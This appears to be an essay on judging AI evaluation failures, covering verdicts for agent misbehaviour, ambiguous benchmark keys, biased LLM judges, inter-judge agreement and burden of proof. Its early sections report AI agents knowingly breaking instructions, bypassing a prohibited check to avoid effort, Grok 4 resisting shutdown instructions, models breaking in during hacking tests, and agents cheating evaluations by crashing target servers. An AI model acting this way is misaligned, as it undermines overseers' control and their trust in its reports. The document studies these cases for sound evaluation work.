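The word "misaligned" can refer to different kinds of failure. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* applies it even to an agent that misinterprets an underspecified request. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reserves it for an AI that knowingly violates the user's intent, and classifies harm the AI causes unknowingly as a mistake. Mythos 5 fits neither of the essay's categories well, because it sometimes acknowledged a risk of real harm without accepting that the harm was real. Three verdicts describe such cases better.

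| Verdict | What the evaluator has to show | What should change the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions were at fault | An admissible reading supported the action, and the agent had no strong reason to doubt it | Stating the missing priority or limit |
| The agent was careless | It was pursuing the assigned task but ignored an instruction, evidence or a risk that it should have considered | Making the instruction or risk hard to ignore, or offering a way to stop |
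| The agent pursued an aim of its own | The action served a purpose that nobody had assigned, and the agent knew that people would object | Removing whatever made the action useful for that purpose |

The first verdict means that the agent made no error. The other two mean that it did, but they call for different responses. A clearer warning may be enough for a careless agent, but an agent with its own aim might look for a way around it.

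If an agent behaves better after its instructions are clarified, that doesn't prove the original instructions were at fault. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* reports that Gemini 3 broke its instructions, apparently knowingly, in 16 of 20 runs in which a tool it depended on failed to return a number. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar case in which Gemini 3 Pro stopped breaking a rule about which tool to use once the prompt said what to do if the tool failed. The original prompt didn't cover tool failure, but an agent can usually handle such a gap by reporting that it can't finish the task as instructed.

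A better way to detect a misunderstanding is to describe the situation to a separate copy of the model and ask what the agent should do. Researchers tried this with Kimi K2 Thinking, according to the same essay. They asked the model to add an automatic check to a code library and then save its work, but the library already contained many errors that made the check fail. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check in a way the prompt prohibited. A separate copy, asked for advice, never recommended leaving the errors unfixed, so the agent hadn't misunderstood the task. The agent also used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests it was avoiding effort.

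The researchers then looked for signs of concealment. They let Kimi choose between a narrow review that would miss the workaround and a broad one that would reveal it. Kimi didn't favor the narrow review after cheating. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real, but they found no substantial evidence that the model was knowingly acting against the developer. A model might also show no preference for the narrow review because it suspected a test or didn't understand the choice.

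METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to ask similar questions after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these include whether the agent tried to deceive people and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned tasks in its four incidents. Using tools that read the models' internal states, it found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but considered them inconclusive. Anthropic arranged for METR to investigate independently, and METR had published no report on the incidents by late November 2026.

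On the present evidence, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 are best judged careless. The same verdict fits Grok 4's resistance to clearly worded shutdown instructions, since its assigned task was to finish the math problems, although nobody has shown that it would behave the same way when more was at stake. The people who set up the hacking exercises share the blame, because their instructions gave the models false information about the internet connection and set no limits on the search.

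## Reaching and reporting a verdict

An evaluator who calls a deviation an error has to show that the task fixed the norm and that no admissible reading of the prompt supports the output. If the task left the norm open, the output has to violate every norm that experts seriously defend. It also helps to know whether the deviation recurs and whether it persists when the prompt is clearer, but this is only evidence, mostly about what kind of error it was.

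A departure doesn't have to recur to be an error, since a single lapse is still an error. Nor does recurrence prove that a departure is an error, because a correct answer will differ from a faulty answer key every time.

If a deviation persists under a prompt that rules out the rival reading, a misreading can't explain it. If it disappears, the evaluator still has to decide whether the original reading was reasonable, because an unreasonable misreading is itself an error. Dewey calls a failure fragile when minor changes to the task restore success. She takes this as a sign that the answerer has the relevant ability but didn't use it, which still counts as a failure.

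### A car that loses 10% a year

Truong and colleagues found that many answer keys in the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K treat depreciation and percentage growth as linear, and they count those keys as wrong. Suppose a question of this kind says that a car bought for \$20,000 depreciates at a constant rate of 10% a year, and asks what it is worth after three years. The key says \$14,000, which takes off \$2,000 a year. A model answers \$14,580 in all 50 runs, because it takes 10% off the remaining value each year:

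$$20{,}000 \times 0.9^3 = 14{,}580$$

The model has made no error, because the question doesn't specify what the 10% is a percentage of, and a careful person could easily take it to be the car's current value. An evaluator who relied on recurrence would wrongly conclude that the model follows a faulty rule, since the deviation recurs every time.

The key is harder to judge. Accountants often use straight-line depreciation, which subtracts the same amount every year, so \$14,000 is defensible too. The prompt seems to be at fault here. If the question were about a town whose population grows by 10% a year, the linear reading would be much harder to defend, and I would call the key wrong.

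Adding "of its purchase price" to the question leaves \$14,000 as the only correct answer. A model that still answers \$14,580 has made an error, but that doesn't make its answer to the original question wrong. An answer of \$6,000, which is the value lost rather than the value left, is an error on either reading, even if it appears in only one run out of 50.

### Fixing the norm and hiding the names

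Before seeing the answers, an evaluator who will judge errors should write down the norm, the admissible readings and the rule for undecided cases, because it is tempting to adjust the norm afterward. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators define precisely and in advance what they are measuring. It also recommends preregistration, in which researchers agree on their aims and methods before collecting data.

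Evaluators often improve a prompt after seeing how models fail. The improved prompt may fit only those failures, so the Network advises evaluators to adjust it on different items from those they use for the final results. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustments and 20–30% for the reported score.

An evaluator can fix a norm in advance and still test the wrong ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) discusses this as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is intended to measure. For example, listing every move of the Tower of Hanoi is a better test of execution than of reasoning.

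Judges shouldn't know which model gave an answer. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had three models judge 30 blog posts that the same models had written. Changing only the name on a post shifted the share of preference votes by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12.

Hiding the names of the models being judged may not stop a model from favoring its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Revealing the names slightly weakened this preference.

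In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style from the comparison and got a different result. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no prose to recognize. Self-preference disappeared when the judging was blind, but returned when the researchers labeled a set as the judge's own, whether or not it was. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two studies is that models favor a familiar style of writing, which hiding the writer's name doesn't remove. Evaluators should therefore use judges from several model families and exclude the model under test.

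### Measuring agreement between judges

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and a model's answers to 200 of them don't match the key. Two judges independently decide whether each of the 200 is an error. They agree that 100 are errors and 60 are not. They disagree on the other 40, and each judge calls a different 20 of them errors.

The judges agree on 80% of the answers, but some of this agreement would occur by chance. Each judge says yes 60% of the time, so two judges who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the chance agreement $p_e$, as a share of the most it could:

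$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. No single value is high enough for every purpose.

A low kappa can show that the categories are too fine. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had two experts judge 100 responses to users who had challenged a model's answer, labeling whether the model had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. The experts agreed on 69% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.54. When the researchers merged the four categories into two, keeping the claim and giving it up, kappa rose to 0.67. An evaluator who counts every softened claim as sycophancy relies on a distinction that experts find difficult.

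Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels but had a kappa of only 0.067, because almost every label was "correct". If two judges each approve 96% of answers, chance produces about 92% agreement, so even careful judges have little room to exceed it. The paper also reports an adjusted figure of 0.853, which assumes chance agreement is 50%. But that measure would give a perfect score to two judges who approved everything without reading it. It is better to publish the raw agreement and kappa together with how often each judge used each category.

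Including answers already known to be right or wrong provides a further check on the judges. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) describes an audit that mixed 164 disputed answers with 50 known to be right and 50 known to be wrong. Judges who misjudge the known answers aren't reliable, even if they agree with one another.

### Auditing passes as well as failures

Stanovich and West observed that critics of research on human irrationality reject a norm only when most people violate it. An evaluator who rechecks only a model's failures has the same bias, because this rechecking can lower the measured error rate but never raise it.

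The bias is easy to build into a procedure. The Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs", which is sensible for finding bugs but leaves ordinary passes with less scrutiny. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a benchmark cleanup in which researchers inspected only questions that at least one model had missed. They acknowledge that this overlooks ambiguous questions where every model's answer happened to match the key.

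A correct answer can hide faulty reasoning. *SEABED* (2026), a test of reasoning about audio recordings, examined the explanations that three models gave for their answers. Among correct answers, the share whose explanation was unsupported or contradicted by the recording ranged from 8.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 26.1% for MERaLiON-3-10B. A bad explanation doesn't prove that the model guessed, but a correct answer with such an explanation is weak evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure.

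Agents can also pass by cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report searching the test logs of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In at least 4.8% of the logs from an internal hacking benchmark, the agent succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

Judges can also wrongly condemn a pass. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), an AI auditor sometimes mistook an honest slip for fabrication or a standard approximation for a change to the problem. Two of its false accusations arose because the problem was faulty and the model's attempts to work around the fault looked suspicious. Judges should therefore give a pass the same presumption of innocence as a failure.

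### A worked audit

The two judges in the example look for the reason behind each of the 60 answers they both cleared. They find 24 faulty keys and 36 admissible readings. They discuss the 40 answers they disagreed on but can't settle them, so these stay undecided. They then audit a random 100 of the 800 passes and find 3 that were right only by accident, for instance because two mistakes canceled out. At that rate, about 24 of the 800 passes were right only by accident.

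| Verdict | Items | Counts as an error | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty key | 24 | No | The key or the grader |
| Admissible reading | 36 | No | The prompt |
| Undecided | 40 | Only in the upper figure | The prompt or key, once the judges can agree |
| Error | 100 | Yes | The elicitation or the model |
| Right only by accident | About 24 (estimate) | Yes, if the test measures reasoning | The scoring, and then the elicitation or the model |

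The lowest error rate counts none of the undecided answers and the highest counts all of them:

$$\frac{100 + 24}{1000} = 12.4\% \qquad \frac{100 + 24 + 40}{1000} = 16.4\%$$

The evaluator should report an error rate between 12.4% and 16.4% instead of the original 20%. If the test is meant to measure only whether final answers are correct, the accidental passes don't count as errors and the range is 10% to 14%.

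The range from 12.4% to 16.4% covers only the undecided answers, not the larger uncertainty from auditing only a sample of the passes. Finding 3 accidents in 100 passes is compatible, at the 95% level, with about 5 to 68 accidents in all 800. Including this uncertainty would widen the range to roughly 10.5% to 20.8%, so the original 20% might be about right, though for the wrong reasons. If the judges audited 400 passes and found 12 accidents, the upper limit would fall to about 18%.

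*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) applies similar categories to real tests. Its experts attributed each apparent failure to the model, the grader or the benchmark. They blamed the benchmark if a problem omitted an assumption that solvers needed and couldn't infer unambiguously. They had no category for undecided cases, which simplifies the result but forces a verdict when the evidence is balanced.

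### When developers judge their own models

A model's developer has the best access to its logs and internal states, but also benefits whenever an apparent error is blamed on a faulty answer key instead of the model. Anthropic, for example, had to revise its first, more lenient judgment of its models' break-ins during hacking tests.

It is fairer for the developer to supply evidence and argue for any excuse, and for an outside evaluator to decide by criteria both sides have seen in advance. Outside evaluators can also have a stake in the verdict, especially if the developer pays them. So they should publish the disputed items where they can, and apply any excuse they accept for one model to all the others.

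An audit can also assign a second reviewer to argue against the first. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions, including 60 that all twelve tested models had solved, without seeing any model's answers. A second reviewer was told to defend the published key, and an objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. Of 136 objections, 125 stood. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points.

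Both rounds relied on AI models, however, so the reviewers may have shared some of the tested models' mistakes. On 94 questions that no model had solved, at least eight of the twelve models agreed on the same alternative to the key. The reviewers upheld the objection to the key for 59 of these, and in 45 cases the reviewer's own answer matched the models'. This could mean that the key was wrong or that the reviewer and the models had learned the same error. The Network recommends checking AI judges against human judgments on a representative sample, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

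### How much proof a charge needs

The right burden of proof depends on what happens if the verdict is wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that an output is an error, $F$ the cost of a false charge and $M$ the cost of missing a real fault. Acting on the charge is better when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a developer trains a model on the verdicts, a false charge of error trains the model to give up a good answer. If this is four times as harmful as leaving a real error uncorrected, the developer should train only on charges that are more than 80% likely to be right. The threshold may be much lower for investigating an agent that may have attacked a real company. Missing a fault there might do nine times as much harm as a needless investigation, in which case a probability of fault above 10% is enough to investigate.

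If each of the 40 undecided answers has an even chance of being an error, the developer should leave them out of training, but someone deciding whether the model is safe to use should look into them. A published report has both kinds of reader, which is a good reason to give the range and let them weigh missed errors against false alarms for themselves. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* includes a scoring policy that counts an answer as wrong unless all three judges accept it. This may suit a cautious buyer, but in a ranking it would penalize models whose answers are hard to judge.

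More serious charges need more proof. If the evidence that an agent carelessly ignored an instruction is strong but the evidence that it was pursuing its own aim is weak, the evaluator should report only the carelessness.

### Choosing the repair

An evaluator who corrects a faulty key has to rescore every model and should tell anyone who has reused the questions. Land and Bikel found that mistakes in GSM8K and other sources reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants. Sometimes the key is right and the fault is in the grader. According to Truong and colleagues, GSM8K's automated grader takes the last number in a response as the answer, so a model that wrote "The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs \$1.05" would fail the bat-and-ball puzzle.

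If the model's reading was admissible, the evaluator should reword the prompt or accept both answers. Some undecided items can't be repaired because no answer is clearly best. Land and Bikel think such items may still be usable as training data on preferences, where the noise averages out, but are poorly suited to ranking models.

It is worth trying to fix a genuine error by changing the elicitation first. Elicitation is the setup an evaluator uses to draw out a model's abilities, including the prompt, the settings and the room the model has to reason. If a better setup corrects the answer, the developer can give users that setup instead of retraining the model.

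The model itself needs repair when the error persists on new questions with a clear prompt and enough room to answer. After the repair, the developer should retest the model on cases where its old behavior was right. For example, training a model to resist users' false claims can also make it ignore good evidence.
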